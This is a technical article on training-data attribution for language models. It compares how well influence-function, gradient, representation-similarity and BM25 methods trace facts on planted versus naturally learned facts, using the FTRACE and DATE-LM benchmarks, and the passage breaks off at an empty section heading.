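# Training-data attribution on planted facts and on naturally learned facts: how large the accuracy gap is and what it means

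## What does it mean to trace a fact to its source, and how do planted facts differ from natural ones?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of a model's training data led to a particular output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that scores each training example by its importance to that output. Researchers have used these scores to debug models, detect poisoned or mislabelled examples and choose training data.

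For language models, a narrower form of the problem is fact tracing, which means finding the training text from which a model learned a fact, such as the text that led it to complete "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and the first quantitative benchmark for the task.

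It is hard to check whether a method has found a fact's true sources, because nobody has a list of the documents that taught a given model where Curie was born. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that dozens of differently worded articles may state such a fact, alongside sentences about where other people were born. Many researchers therefore test their methods on planted facts, which they add to the training data themselves so that they know which documents teach each one. They hope that a method that finds those documents will also find the sources of natural facts, the real facts that a model learns from ordinary text.

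### From query to ranked list

Akyürek and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with the query "Mishal Husain works for ___", whose correct answer is the BBC. The model, Google's mT5-base, has 580 million parameters and fills in blanks. Its training examples are Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out.

To trace the answer, a method ranks a candidate pool of documents. The pool holds every sentence that the data set marks as stating the fact (the supporting documents), the 100 sentences that an ordinary word-search score ranks highest, 100 random sentences whose blank has the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. Sentences that resemble the query without stating the fact are distractors. The method scores each candidate against the query, and sorting by score gives the ranked list.

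The three methods in the printed example agree on the top place. It goes to a sentence about *Star Spell*, a BBC series of 2005 on which Husain took over as word pronouncer, and the data set labels it as supporting. After that they part ways:

- The method that compares the model's internal activations puts a sentence about *The Vicar of Dibley* second. It is a BBC sitcom with no connection to Husain.
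- The method that compares gradients goes on to a Pakistani physicist named Tasneem Zehra Husain and then to an Abdul Aziz Husain, born in Kuching.
- Word search returns the *Star Spell* sentence again with a different blank, then a sentence about some man who "now works for the BBC".

Three ranked results for one query are too few to characterise a method, but the mistakes are the sort one would expect, such as matches on a shared answer, surname or phrase. The top-ranked sentence has a small problem too, since it never states that Husain works for the BBC, though a reader would probably infer it.

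### Four families of method

Influence functions have the most theory behind them. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. Retraining the model once for each deleted point is far too slow, so they approximated the result.

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on document $z$, the quantity that training pushes down. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right words. Training on $n$ documents yields parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Now give one document a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift at the rate

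$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse lets a document move the parameters a long way where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep. Deleting the document amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule then gives the approximate rise in the loss on a query $q$. Without the constant $1/n$, that is the influence score:

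$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence score is the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the document gradient. With no minus sign in front, a positive score means that removing the document would make the model less confident in its answer. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) interpret positive scores the same way in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. Some papers add a minus sign because they report the effect of adding weight to a document instead of removing it.

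The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward there in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually break these assumptions and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Even the exact effect of leaving out one document varies with the randomness of retraining, and it can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. For example, if thirty articles state a fact, the model may learn it just as well from any twenty-nine.

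The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have about $3 \times 10^{17}$ entries for mT5-base. Practical versions therefore replace it with a smaller approximation, and they differ mainly in how they construct it. EK-FAC uses a layer-by-layer factorisation. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which corrects for the typical size of each parameter's gradient, then does much the same as TRAK, and finally scales every gradient to unit length. Here, "curvature-corrected influence" refers to all of these methods.

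The second family drops the Hessian altogether and compares the two gradients directly:

$$\text{dot product} = \nabla L(q)^\top \nabla L(z), \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\nabla L(q)^\top \nabla L(z)}{\|\nabla L(q)\|\,\|\nabla L(z)\|}$$

The method TracIn gives a justification for using the dot product of the query's gradient and the document's gradient. A training step on document $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, which changes the loss on the query $q$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(q)^\top\nabla L(z)$. The dot product therefore estimates how much that step helped, and TracIn adds up these estimates over several saved checkpoints of the model. A few documents with very large gradients can dominate the dot product whatever the query is. The cosine avoids this by ignoring gradient size.

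Representation similarity is the cosine between the model's internal activations $h$ on the query $q$ and on the document $z$, $h(q)^\top h(z) / (\|h(q)\|\,\|h(z)\|)$, and it uses no gradients. Akyürek and colleagues average the activations over the words and try various layers, while Yu and colleagues use the last word position in the final layer. The formula doesn't involve training, so no derivation shows that the model learned anything from a document with high similarity.

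BM25, a ranking method from search engines, scores a document by adding points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words, diminishing returns for repeated ones and a deduction for long documents. It doesn't use a language model, so its ranking would be the same for a model that had never trained on any of the documents. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) therefore classes BM25 and representation similarity as baselines, not attribution methods. BM25 is still hard to beat at finding documents that state a fact, but that is a different task from finding the documents that changed the model's answer.

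### Scoring a ranked list

Two measures recur throughout this literature. The reciprocal rank of a query is 1 divided by the rank of its first supporting document, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over queries. Recall@k is the share of a query's supporting documents that appear among the k highest-ranked, again averaged. Suppose that a method has ranked a pool for three invented queries:

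| Query | Supporting documents | Their ranks | Reciprocal rank | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2, 5, 9, 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 20 | 1 to 10, 101 to 110 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.83 | 0.75 |

MRR would stay at 0.83 even if query C's other nineteen documents had all ranked at the bottom of the pool, which is a serious flaw for someone who wants to find every source of a fact. Recall@10 can never exceed 0.50 for query C, even with a perfect ranking, because only ten of its twenty documents can appear in the top ten.

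Yu and colleagues avoid that ceiling by setting the cutoff to N, the number of supporting documents. On the lists above, their Recall@N is 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 0.50 for C, an average of 0.58. Chang and colleagues use Recall@10 to mean the share of queries with at least one supporting document in the top ten, which is 1.00 here. Recall for the same three rankings is therefore 0.58, 0.75 or 1.00, depending on the definition, so it is unsafe to compare recall figures across papers without checking how each paper defines the term.

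Akyürek and colleagues also state that their small pools give an upper bound on MRR, because searching the whole training set would add more distractors but no more supporting documents.

### Planted facts: invented and altered

Benchmarks for fact tracing use four kinds of fact: invented facts, altered facts, real facts that a model learned in pretraining (the main round of training), and real facts that it learned in fine-tuning (a later, shorter round on a smaller data set). Papers often group these together, but they differ a good deal in how sure anyone can be of a fact's true source.

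An invented fact concerns made-up entities or rules. Akyürek and colleagues number their entities and relate them at random, which gives queries such as "entity-3300 was written in ___". Before fine-tuning, mT5 answered none of these correctly. Yu and colleagues add new function names to a model's vocabulary and teach it that each function returns a fixed value. They also teach it arbitrary rules, such as sorting vehicles into different queues depending on whether they have stalled. Their test queries use phrasings that no training document contains.

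For a planted fact, the list of documents that state it is complete, because no earlier text could have stated it. But if fifty documents state the fact, the label doesn't show how to divide the credit among them. Documents about other invented functions plausibly help too, by teaching the model that such functions return constants, but the benchmark counts those documents as wrong answers.

Jiao and colleagues make altered facts by swapping an entity in a true statement for a closely related but wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the statement is coherent but false. They did this because the supporting documents in earlier benchmarks shared so many words with the query that BM25 and representation similarity could do well on overlap alone.

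The researchers still know which documents they altered, but the model had already learned a lot about both companies from its pretraining text, which probably included the true version many times. Because the researchers chose a replacement similar to the original, the model may already have assigned the false answer a fairly high probability. If so, unlabelled pretraining text is also partly responsible for that answer.

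### T-REx, and where labels for natural facts come from

Tests on real facts need a way to determine which sentences support each fact, and most use T-REx for this. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) matched 11 million facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, to 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts (6.2 million sentences). Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, for example Andorra, official language, Catalan. Software did the matching by distant supervision, which assumes that a text mentioning entities linked in Wikidata expresses that link.

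In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote a sentence template for each of 41 T-REx relations, producing prompts such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". They warned that T-REx's automatic matching of facts to Wikipedia text can be noisy, although T-REx's creators had measured an accuracy of 97.8% on a test set. T-REx combines three matching procedures, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) lists their accuracies as 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88.

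Those figures may overstate how accurate the labels are for fact tracing. According to the *T-REx* project page, crowdworkers marked a triple as true if the document explicitly mentioned it, but fact tracing needs the right *sentence*. The sample record on the same page ties the Andorra–Catalan triple to the abstract's opening sentence, where "Catalan" appears only in a bracket that introduces the country's name in that language. A later sentence states the official language. The record illustrates a file format and may not be typical, but *FactNet* (2026) also describes false matches in sentences with several entities. The accuracy figures also cover only the labels that exist. If the software missed a sentence because of how it words a fact, that sentence counts as a distractor, and a method that ranks it first gets a lower score.

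Studies also use T-REx in different ways. Akyürek and colleagues count 83 supporting examples per query on average, because one sentence yields several examples with different blanks. Chang and colleagues count 2.5 supporting sentences per fact, in a pool of 19.6 million.

### Natural facts: learned in fine-tuning, learned in pretraining

Akyürek and colleagues tried to identify the sources of real facts with some of the certainty that planted facts allow. They tested mT5 on T-REx facts before and after fine-tuning it on the T-REx sentences, and kept only the queries where the right answer was outside the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. Since the model acquired these answers during fine-tuning, the fine-tuning sentences that state each fact ought to be its source.

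They themselves give two reasons for caution. The first is that knowing a fact is a matter of degree. A model that gives the right answer with 10% probability partly knows it, and mT5's pretraining data had already included all of Wikipedia, so for some queries fine-tuning may only have strengthened what the model partly knew. The second is that a model can infer a fact from text that doesn't state it. It could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that places his birth in Honolulu, but T-REx mostly labels literal statements. So the fine-tuning set very likely contains much of what taught the model the fact, but the labels can leave out real sources, and part of the learning may have happened during pretraining.

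For facts learned in pretraining, even when the model learned them is unknown, and nobody has annotated the billions of words in the training set. Akyürek and colleagues did isolate a few such facts by comparing checkpoints saved during pretraining. These facts had 2.5 times as many supporting documents as those learned in fine-tuning, presumably because a model learns frequently mentioned facts first. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore confound when the model learned a fact with how often the fact appeared in its training data.

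In one of their main tests, Chang and colleagues rank T-REx sentences for a model they pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text. The sentence counted as correct states the fact, but its exact wording may not have been in the training data.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide the best evidence of how loosely a natural fact is tied to the sentences that state it, because they deleted those sentences and trained a new model. They first trained a small GPT-2-type model on English Wikipedia and looked at 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten places. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentions both entities, as well as those that mention only one of them if that entity is not too common. A new model trained on the remaining text should not have learned these facts.

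On Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. In a parallel experiment on openly licensed text, it fell 3.7 points from 18.8%. These net figures considerably understate the losses, because the filtered model also got some new facts right. With sentences about Warsaw gone, for example, it could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, about two and a half times the net drop of about 100. But it originally got roughly 660 facts right, so it still knew about 400 of them after the removal of nearly every sentence that could have stated them.

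It is unclear how much to conclude from the survivors. The filter matches names and their known variants, so it will have missed some mentions. The test is multiple choice, and a model can pick the right city for a person based on what it has learned about similar people. The experiment also used small models and only one random seed. Even allowing generously for these limits, the result is a problem for fact tracing on pretraining data, because a benchmark that treats the sentences stating a fact as its source will score methods against a partly wrong answer key.

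### What a planted score is for

Whoever plants a fact already knows which documents teach it, so they don't need attribution to find them. A method's score on planted facts is useful for predicting how well it will work on natural facts, whose source documents are unknown. Suppose a method reaches an MRR of 0.9 on invented facts, and a developer uses it to find the documents behind something a model learned in pretraining. The developer can conclude very little from the 0.9 unless scores on the two kinds of fact are known to be correlated. Even without a close correlation, developers could use planted facts to choose a method if the best method on planted facts were reliably the best on natural ones.

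Results on planted facts may not carry over to natural ones. Natural facts involve redundancy (many documents state the same thing) and saturation (the gradient fades for text the model already predicts confidently), and a planted fact can lack both. Yu and colleagues observe that BM25 beats the gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Those benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task all at once, so nobody can tell from the published scores which difference is responsible. They therefore use a planted benchmark in which they vary one property at a time, such as the number of documents per fact. This makes the cause much easier to identify, although the facts are still invented.

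Natural facts are an imperfect test of attribution methods. If T-REx labels miss real sources, or if shared wording gives BM25 an advantage, a gradient method can look worse on natural facts without being any worse at finding the examples the model learned from.

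## What did the first benchmark with both kinds of fact find?

Akyürek and colleagues built their benchmark, FTRACE, in two parts, FTRACE-TREx with real facts from T-REx and FTRACE-Synth with invented ones. They fine-tuned mT5-base on each part and tested gradient comparison, representation similarity and BM25 on both. BM25 ranked first on the real facts and last on the invented ones.

### The two halves

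FTRACE-TREx has 1,560,453 training examples and 31,479 queries, all in the same fill-in-the-blank form as the query about Mishal Husain.

The researchers worried that this half disadvantaged gradient methods in two ways. The model might already know many of the facts, in which case fine-tuning would teach it little and leave little to trace. The queries also share words with the sentences that answer them, which helps BM25. They designed FTRACE-Synth to remove both problems.

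The benchmark's planted facts involve 5,000 entities with numbers for names, each spelled four ways ("4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV"). The researchers linked the entities at random through 37 relations from T-REx, which gave 50,000 facts. They also wrote a second phrasing for each relation, so that "was born in" also appears as "birth place is". Every training example states two facts with names blanked out, and varying the pairings and blanks produced 3.19 million examples. The queries cover 5,000 of the facts in two spellings each.

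The spellings matter because the BM25 program splits text at spaces, so it treats "entity-2686", "2686-entity" and "entity-MMDCLXXXVI" as unrelated words. Real names vary much less. An earlier version of the paper, *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), gives an average of 1.32 forms per subject or object in T-REx.

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"*, the public release includes only the real-fact half, FTRACE-TREx. This may be one reason later studies reused it so much more than FTRACE-Synth.

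### Which queries count, and what the pool guarantees

All the main scores come from queries whose answers mT5 learned during fine-tuning, which the researchers call the finetune-learned slice. This slice is probably a minority of the queries. When Yu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the smaller mT5-small and a slightly different rule, 8,437 of the 31,479 queries went from wrong to right.

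Comparing gradients is slow. Scoring one query's candidate pool, which averages fewer than 400 examples, took about 15 minutes on V100 graphics processors. At that rate, searching all 1.56 million examples would take around six weeks per query.

The small pool makes MRR an upper bound for the two model-based methods but not for BM25. BM25's own top 100 results are always in the pool, so its score is almost exactly what a full search would give. (If the first supporting sentence ranks below 100, its reciprocal rank is under 0.01 either way.)

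A method that scores below BM25 in the pool would therefore also score below it in a full search. But a method that beats BM25 in the pool might lose its lead once it had to reject millions more distractors. So the result on real facts would hold in a full search, while the result on invented facts might not.

### The scores

The paper's version of TracIn adds up the gradient cosine over three checkpoints, with each gradient rescaled roughly as the optimiser rescaled it in training. Without the cosine's scaling to unit length, the best MRR on real facts with pretraining checkpoints fell by 33 points. The researchers ran each model-based method on the real facts with both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and TracIn used checkpoints from the corresponding stage of training.

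The paper reports MRR on a scale where 100 is perfect. Each figure is an average over 200-query samples, three for the real facts and two for the invented ones.

| Method | Real facts, pretrained model | Real facts, fine-tuned model | Invented facts, fine-tuned model | Gap, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 87.7 | 10 |
| TracIn | 62.4 | 48.6 | 100.0 | 51 |
| Representation similarity | 60.6 | 64.3 | 99.6 | 35 |
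| TracIn and representation similarity, summed | 67.7 | 58.5 | 100.0 | 41 |
| Same answer only | 14.5 | 14.5 | 36.5 | 22 |

TracIn scored about 51 points lower on real facts than on invented ones, representation similarity about 35 points lower, and BM25 about 10 points lower. TracIn did best on invented facts, 12 points ahead of BM25, but worst on real facts, 29 points behind BM25, so someone who chose a method using only invented facts would have picked the worst one for real facts.

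The difference of 51 is the fairest figure for TracIn because both scores come from a fine-tuned model. With pretraining checkpoints, the real-fact score was higher and the difference shrinks to 38, but the model learned none of the invented facts during pretraining, so there is no matching score for them.

TracIn and representation similarity both score at the ceiling on the invented facts, so the test can't show which is better. Their comparison with BM25 is also uneven, because the researchers chose the best layers for each of the two methods by comparing scores but left BM25 at its default settings. The best choice for both methods was the embedding layer, the model's first, where a word's vector does not yet depend on the words around it. The researchers took this as a sign that much of representation similarity's success comes from matching words.

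### Why Recall@10 points the wrong way

TracIn's lower Recall@10 on invented facts (8.0, against 56.0 on real ones) does not mean it did worse on them, because 8.0 is nearly the best possible score. Each invented fact has so many supporting examples that ten correct results are a small fraction of them, and 99.5% of the examples in TracIn's top ten stated the fact (its Precision@10).

The paper gives 62 supporting examples per fact, which would allow a Recall@10 of up to 16%. But if 9.95 correct results are 8.02% of the total, the total is about 124, and the same calculation for BM25 and for representation similarity also gives 124. This is consistent with the size of the data set, since 3.19 million examples with two facts each, spread over 50,000 facts, come to about 128 examples per fact. The 62 may count only one of the two facts in each example. With 124 supporting examples, the highest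 possible Recall@10 is 8.1%.

On real facts the researchers scored whole sentences, and most facts have few supporting sentences, so recall can be much higher than in the other half. Recall is therefore only meaningful to compare within each half. On the real facts the methods are close together. With the fine-tuned model, recall was 60.9 for BM25, 57.9 for representation similarity and 56.0 for TracIn. The sum of the two model-based scores reached 61.7, slightly above BM25 but well within the margin of error. BM25's large lead in MRR comes mostly from ranking a supporting sentence first more often.

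### An easier test for every method

The last row of the table is a baseline that gives a score of 1 to every example with the same answer as the query and 0 to the rest. It scores all facts with the answer "London" the same, yet its MRR rises from 14.5 on real facts to 36.5 on invented ones, probably because many real queries share popular answers. The 31,479 T-REx queries have 2,266 different answers, or about 14 facts per answer, while each of the 5,000 invented facts has its own answer. An example with the right answer is therefore more likely to state the right fact when the facts are invented.

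BM25 also improved, by 10 points, on the half that the researchers designed to take away its advantage. This is not so surprising, because MRR rewards only the first hit. If the four spellings are evenly mixed, about one supporting example in sixteen, or around eight of 124, spells both names exactly as the query and its answer do. BM25 needs to rank only one of these first for a perfect reciprocal rank. It is less successful at filling the rest of the top ten, and its Precision@10 was 52%.

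So some of the 51-point gap has nothing to do with gradients. But subtracting the baseline's 22 points doesn't necessarily give the true gap, because a method that already uses more than the answer may gain less from rare answers than the baseline does.

The printed examples raise a further doubt about the perfect score. The paper shows each method's top three results for two invented-fact queries. For the first query, TracIn's top result is right, even though it spells the name "entity-2686" in Roman numerals, but the other two are wrong. For the second query, all three of TracIn's results are wrong. An MRR of 100.0 means the first result was right for every sampled query, so these examples must come from a different configuration or from queries outside the samples. The researchers don't explain the difference.

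### What went wrong on the real facts

The researchers also measured how soon each ranked list reached a sentence with just the right subject or just the right object. TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints scored 99.5 for the subject and 88.7 for the object, but 48.6 for the whole fact. Its top sentence usually had the right subject or object without stating the fact. Its subject score was only slightly above the same-answer baseline's 98.1. In *FASTTRACK* (2024), a later study of fact tracing, TracIn again tended to retrieve sentences with the same blanked-out word as the query.

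BM25's score of 77.6 depends partly on template queries that use the same words as Wikipedia. When *FASTTRACK* ran the FTRACE-TREx queries through paraphrasing software, BM25's precision and recall both fell by a wide margin. The score also measures only how well BM25 finds sentences that state a fact, which may not be the sentences that most affect a model's accuracy. Yu and colleagues report that Park and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy more by deleting TRAK's top-ranked sentences from the same data than by deleting BM25's.

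### How natural were the real facts?

The real facts in the main comparison are only partly natural. mT5, whose pretraining data included Wikipedia, already had the right answer among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the T-REx queries before fine-tuning, and for 47.4% afterward. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the invented facts from 0 to 81%.

The researchers call their recipe "novel fact injection". It is a form of planting, except that the facts are true and the sentences come from Wikipedia. The facts in the finetune-learned slice are thus an intermediate kind, between planted facts and facts learned in pretraining, and the 51-point gap is between invented facts and this intermediate kind.

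Where fine-tuning only strengthened an answer that mT5 partly knew, much of the credit belongs to pretraining text outside the pool, so a method could be correct to give the labelled sentences a low score.

An appendix gives scores for the facts that mT5 learned in pretraining, which the researchers call the pretrain-learned slice. BM25 scored 77.6 on this slice too. TracIn's MRR depended on the checkpoints:

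| When the model learned the facts | TracIn with pretraining checkpoints | TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| In pretraining | 54.5 | 64.2 |
| In fine-tuning | 62.4 | 48.6 |

The researchers warn against comparing the two rows, because the facts learned in pretraining have 2.5 times as many supporting examples.

Comparisons along a row avoid this problem, since the facts stay the same and only the checkpoints change. In both rows TracIn did better with checkpoints from the stage in which the model did not learn the fact. This is hard to reconcile with how TracIn works. It adds up how much each training step helped, so it should work best on the steps where the model learned the fact. The researchers call the result for the finetune-learned slice surprising. All four scores are well below BM25's, and the gap to the invented facts is between 36 and 51 points, depending on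 which score is used.

### The saturation hypothesis

Akyürek and colleagues proposed that saturation explains the difference between the two halves, meaning that if the model already knows a fact when fine-tuning starts, its gradient on the query is near zero and TracIn has no signal. They also suggested that pretraining text may contain many similar sentences, which would spread the influence among them and leave each candidate with a faint share. Invented facts avoid both problems, and TracIn scored 100 on them.

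The saturation hypothesis fits that result, but the study's other results give it mixed support. TracIn scored only 48.6 on the finetune-learned slice, which leaves out the queries that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Single fine-tuning checkpoints, taken at steps 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000, scored 49.1, 47.3 and 48.7, with no sign of the decline that would be expected if saturation set in once fine-tuning had taught the fact. On the facts learned in pretraining, where saturation should do the most harm to fine-tuning checkpoints, those checkpoints did better than the pretraining ones.

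The design can't settle the matter, because FTRACE-Synth differs from FTRACE-TREx in several ways at once. In FTRACE-Synth, the model has no earlier knowledge of the facts, the wording overlaps less, each fact has many more supporting examples, and fewer facts share an answer. The researchers wrote that attribution methods "might have advantages over standard IR methods" (IR is information retrieval, the field that BM25 comes from), but warned that other models could give substantially different results from mT5-base, the only one they tested.

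## How large is the gap when seven methods are run on both kinds of fact in newer models?

Jiao and colleagues made a similar comparison on three newer models, Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have roughly 1, 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models write text from left to right instead of filling in blanks. The benchmark, DATE-LM, tests fact tracing on altered facts and, in an appendix, on real facts from FTRACE-TREx.

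The gap was again large for the gradient methods. Averaged over methods and models, they scored about 0.6 lower on real facts than on altered ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, while BM25's MRR barely changed.

### The methods and the fine-tuning

Five of the seven methods are BM25, representation similarity, the gradient dot product, the gradient cosine and EK-FAC. The other two are also gradient methods:

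- LESS is close to the version of TracIn that Akyürek and colleagues used, but it compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and here uses a single checkpoint.
- DataInf is a cheap form of curvature-corrected influence. Where the exact formula averages a matrix over all the training examples and then inverts it, DataInf inverts first and averages afterwards.

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes through the data with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The methods then scored every example in the fine-tuning set, rather than a preselected pool as in the 2022 benchmark, although the sets are small (5,473 and 6,708 examples). EK-FAC and DataInf have no scores for the 8B model because neither scaled to that size in the researchers' setup.

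### Altered facts: twenty substitutions

The altered facts are based on a collection of true facts that researchers built for ROME, a method for editing facts inside a model. Jiao and colleagues picked twenty answers, such as Italy, opera and Google, and gathered the facts whose correct answer is one of them. They held back 10% of these facts as test questions and used the rest for training.

They replaced the right answer with a fixed wrong one in half of the training examples for each answer, so that Italy became Canada and opera became thriller, and kept the right answer in the other half. They then added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples. That leaves 2,473 examples about the twenty answers, or about 62 altered examples per substitution.

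The column headings in the paper's list of substitutions seem to be swapped. The list gives Canada as the original and Italy as the replacement, but the paper's worked example replaces Italy with Canada. The example record in *Counterfact*, the released version of this data, also runs opposite to the list. Reversing the columns gives twenty different original answers, which matches the description, while the list as printed gives only seventeen.

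### What counts as support for a false answer?

The researchers kept the test questions out of training, so the model didn't learn the answers from altered copies of them. A question became a query only if the fine-tuned model gave the substituted wrong answer in all five attempts. The paper's example is "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", which the model completed with Canada instead of Italy. Its example of an altered training item, about a cheese, is "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", with the answer Canada.

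Jiao and colleagues don't specify which training items count as supporting documents for such a query. Their description of *Counterfact* identifies them as "particularly those with counterfactually corrupted labels". This most naturally means that every item with the same substitution counts, which would make the item about the cheese a supporting document for Ferrero's place of death. A narrower rule might also require the same relation, but their removal test deletes items "per entity", which suggests the broader rule.

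On that reading, the planted half of DATE-LM tests whether methods can find the examples that taught the model a substitution rule, which isn't fact tracing in the usual sense. A supporting document in FTRACE states the fact in the query, while one in the planted half of DATE-LM is connected to the query only because someone replaced Italy with Canada in it.

The researchers also measured how often each model gave the altered and the true answers to the held-back questions, with and without training on these facts:

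| Model | Altered answer, without training | Altered answer, with training | True answer, without training | True answer, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.3% | 9.1% | 24.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% | 13.6% | 51.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 43.6% | 85.5% | 37.2% |

Without the training, the models almost never gave the false answers, so those answers had little support in the pretraining text. After it, the 8B model gave the false answer slightly more often than the true one, which roughly matches the even mix of the two in its training data. A model that had learned a rule would be expected to do this, because nothing in a new question about Italy shows whether the answer should be Italy or Canada.

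The two smaller models learned the substitutions only weakly, so their queries are the minority of cases where the rule took hold. Pythia's query count doesn't match its percentage. The 2,473 training examples are 90% of the total, which leaves about 275 held-back questions, and 9.1% of 275 is 25, but the released data has 66 queries for Pythia. The counts for the two Llama models, 36 and 115, do match their percentages.

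### Real facts: a small part of FTRACE

For the other half, Jiao and colleagues took 285 facts from the public FTRACE data, gave each one ten supporting examples and added 5,000 unrelated ones. The total is only 6,708 examples because one sentence can support several facts. They reworded the examples as instructions to complete a sentence, since these models can't directly fill a gap in the middle of a text. One prompt leaves out the title of an American sitcom that it describes as running on NBC from September 1993 to May 2004.

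Far fewer than 285 facts counted towards the scores, because a query was included only if the model answered it correctly in all five attempts. According to the description of *ftrace*, the released version, this left 30 queries for Pythia, 101 for Llama-3.2-1B and 30 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers don't describe checking that the models learned these facts in fine-tuning, a check that was made for the 2022 benchmark. A model may already have known the sitcom from pretraining, in which case the ten labelled examples taught it little. The real facts in DATE-LM are therefore natural facts that the models may have learned in pretraining, in fine-tuning or partly in each.

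The labels can also be wrong. The example record in *ftrace* is a sentence about the countries where people speak Berber languages, among them Morocco, Algeria and Libya. Its label lists fifteen facts that the sentence supposedly supports, but fourteen of them are that one country borders another, which the sentence never states. A method that ranked the sentence low for a query about Algeria's borders would score worse for what is arguably the right decision, whereas BM25 would score better because the country names match. One record doesn't show how common such errors are, but they are to be expected from T-REx's automatic matching.

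### The scores

The table gives each method's MRR on both kinds of fact, and the last row gives the number of queries in the released data.

| Method | Pythia-1B, altered | Pythia-1B, real | Llama-3.2-1B, altered | Llama-3.2-1B, real | Llama-3.1-8B, altered | Llama-3.1-8B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.771 | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.797 | 0.826 | 0.850 |
| Representation similarity | 0.790 | 0.231 | 0.758 | 0.547 | 0.965 | 0.500 |
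| Gradient dot product | 0.768 | 0.111 | 0.786 | 0.032 | 0.303 | 0.010 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.836 | 0.350 | 0.839 | 0.265 | 0.970 | 0.465 |
| LESS | 0.772 | 0.273 | 0.807 | 0.317 | 0.991 | 0.010 |
| DataInf | 0.765 | 0.129 | 0.785 | 0.032 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.881 | 0.083 | – | – |
| Queries | 66 | 30 | 36 | 101 | 115 | 30 |

All sixteen scores from methods that use the model are lower on real facts. EK-FAC was the best method on altered facts for Llama-3.2-1B and lost 0.80, and on the 8B model LESS fell from almost perfect to 0.010. A random ordering of 6,708 examples, ten of them correct, would also score about 0.01. (Part of the gap comes from the number of correct examples, about 62 per altered query and ten per real one.)

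The gradient cosine lost 0.49, 0.57 and 0.51 on the three models, close to the 51 points out of 100 that TracIn lost in the 2022 benchmark. The match is probably partly luck, since the models, planted facts and pools all differ. Still, these results show that the gap isn't specific to mT5.

With so few queries, small differences in the table mean little. A reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an MRR is at most about 0.09 over 30 independent queries and 0.08 over 36. The altered queries aren't fully independent, because those with the same substitution have the same supporting examples. EK-FAC's lead of 0.04 over the gradient cosine on Llama-3.2-1B could easily be due to chance, but most of the losses on real facts are too large for chance to explain.

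Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods consistently beat BM25 and representation similarity on altered facts. Twelve of the thirteen Recall@50 scores from gradient methods beat BM25 on the same model, but only eight beat representation similarity. For MRR, nine beat BM25 and eight beat representation similarity. On Pythia, representation similarity had the second-best MRR of the seven methods, and BM25 was level with four of the five gradient methods. On the 8B model, representation similarity was within 0.005 of the gradient cosine, and the gradient dot product did much worse than BM25.

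On real facts, BM25 came first on all three models, by 0.25 to 0.35. In July 2026, the benchmark's public ranking, DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards*, had no table for real facts. Its fact-tracing table contained only the paper's own nineteen results, all on altered facts, and BM25 held places 16 to 18.

### Does word overlap explain the reversal?

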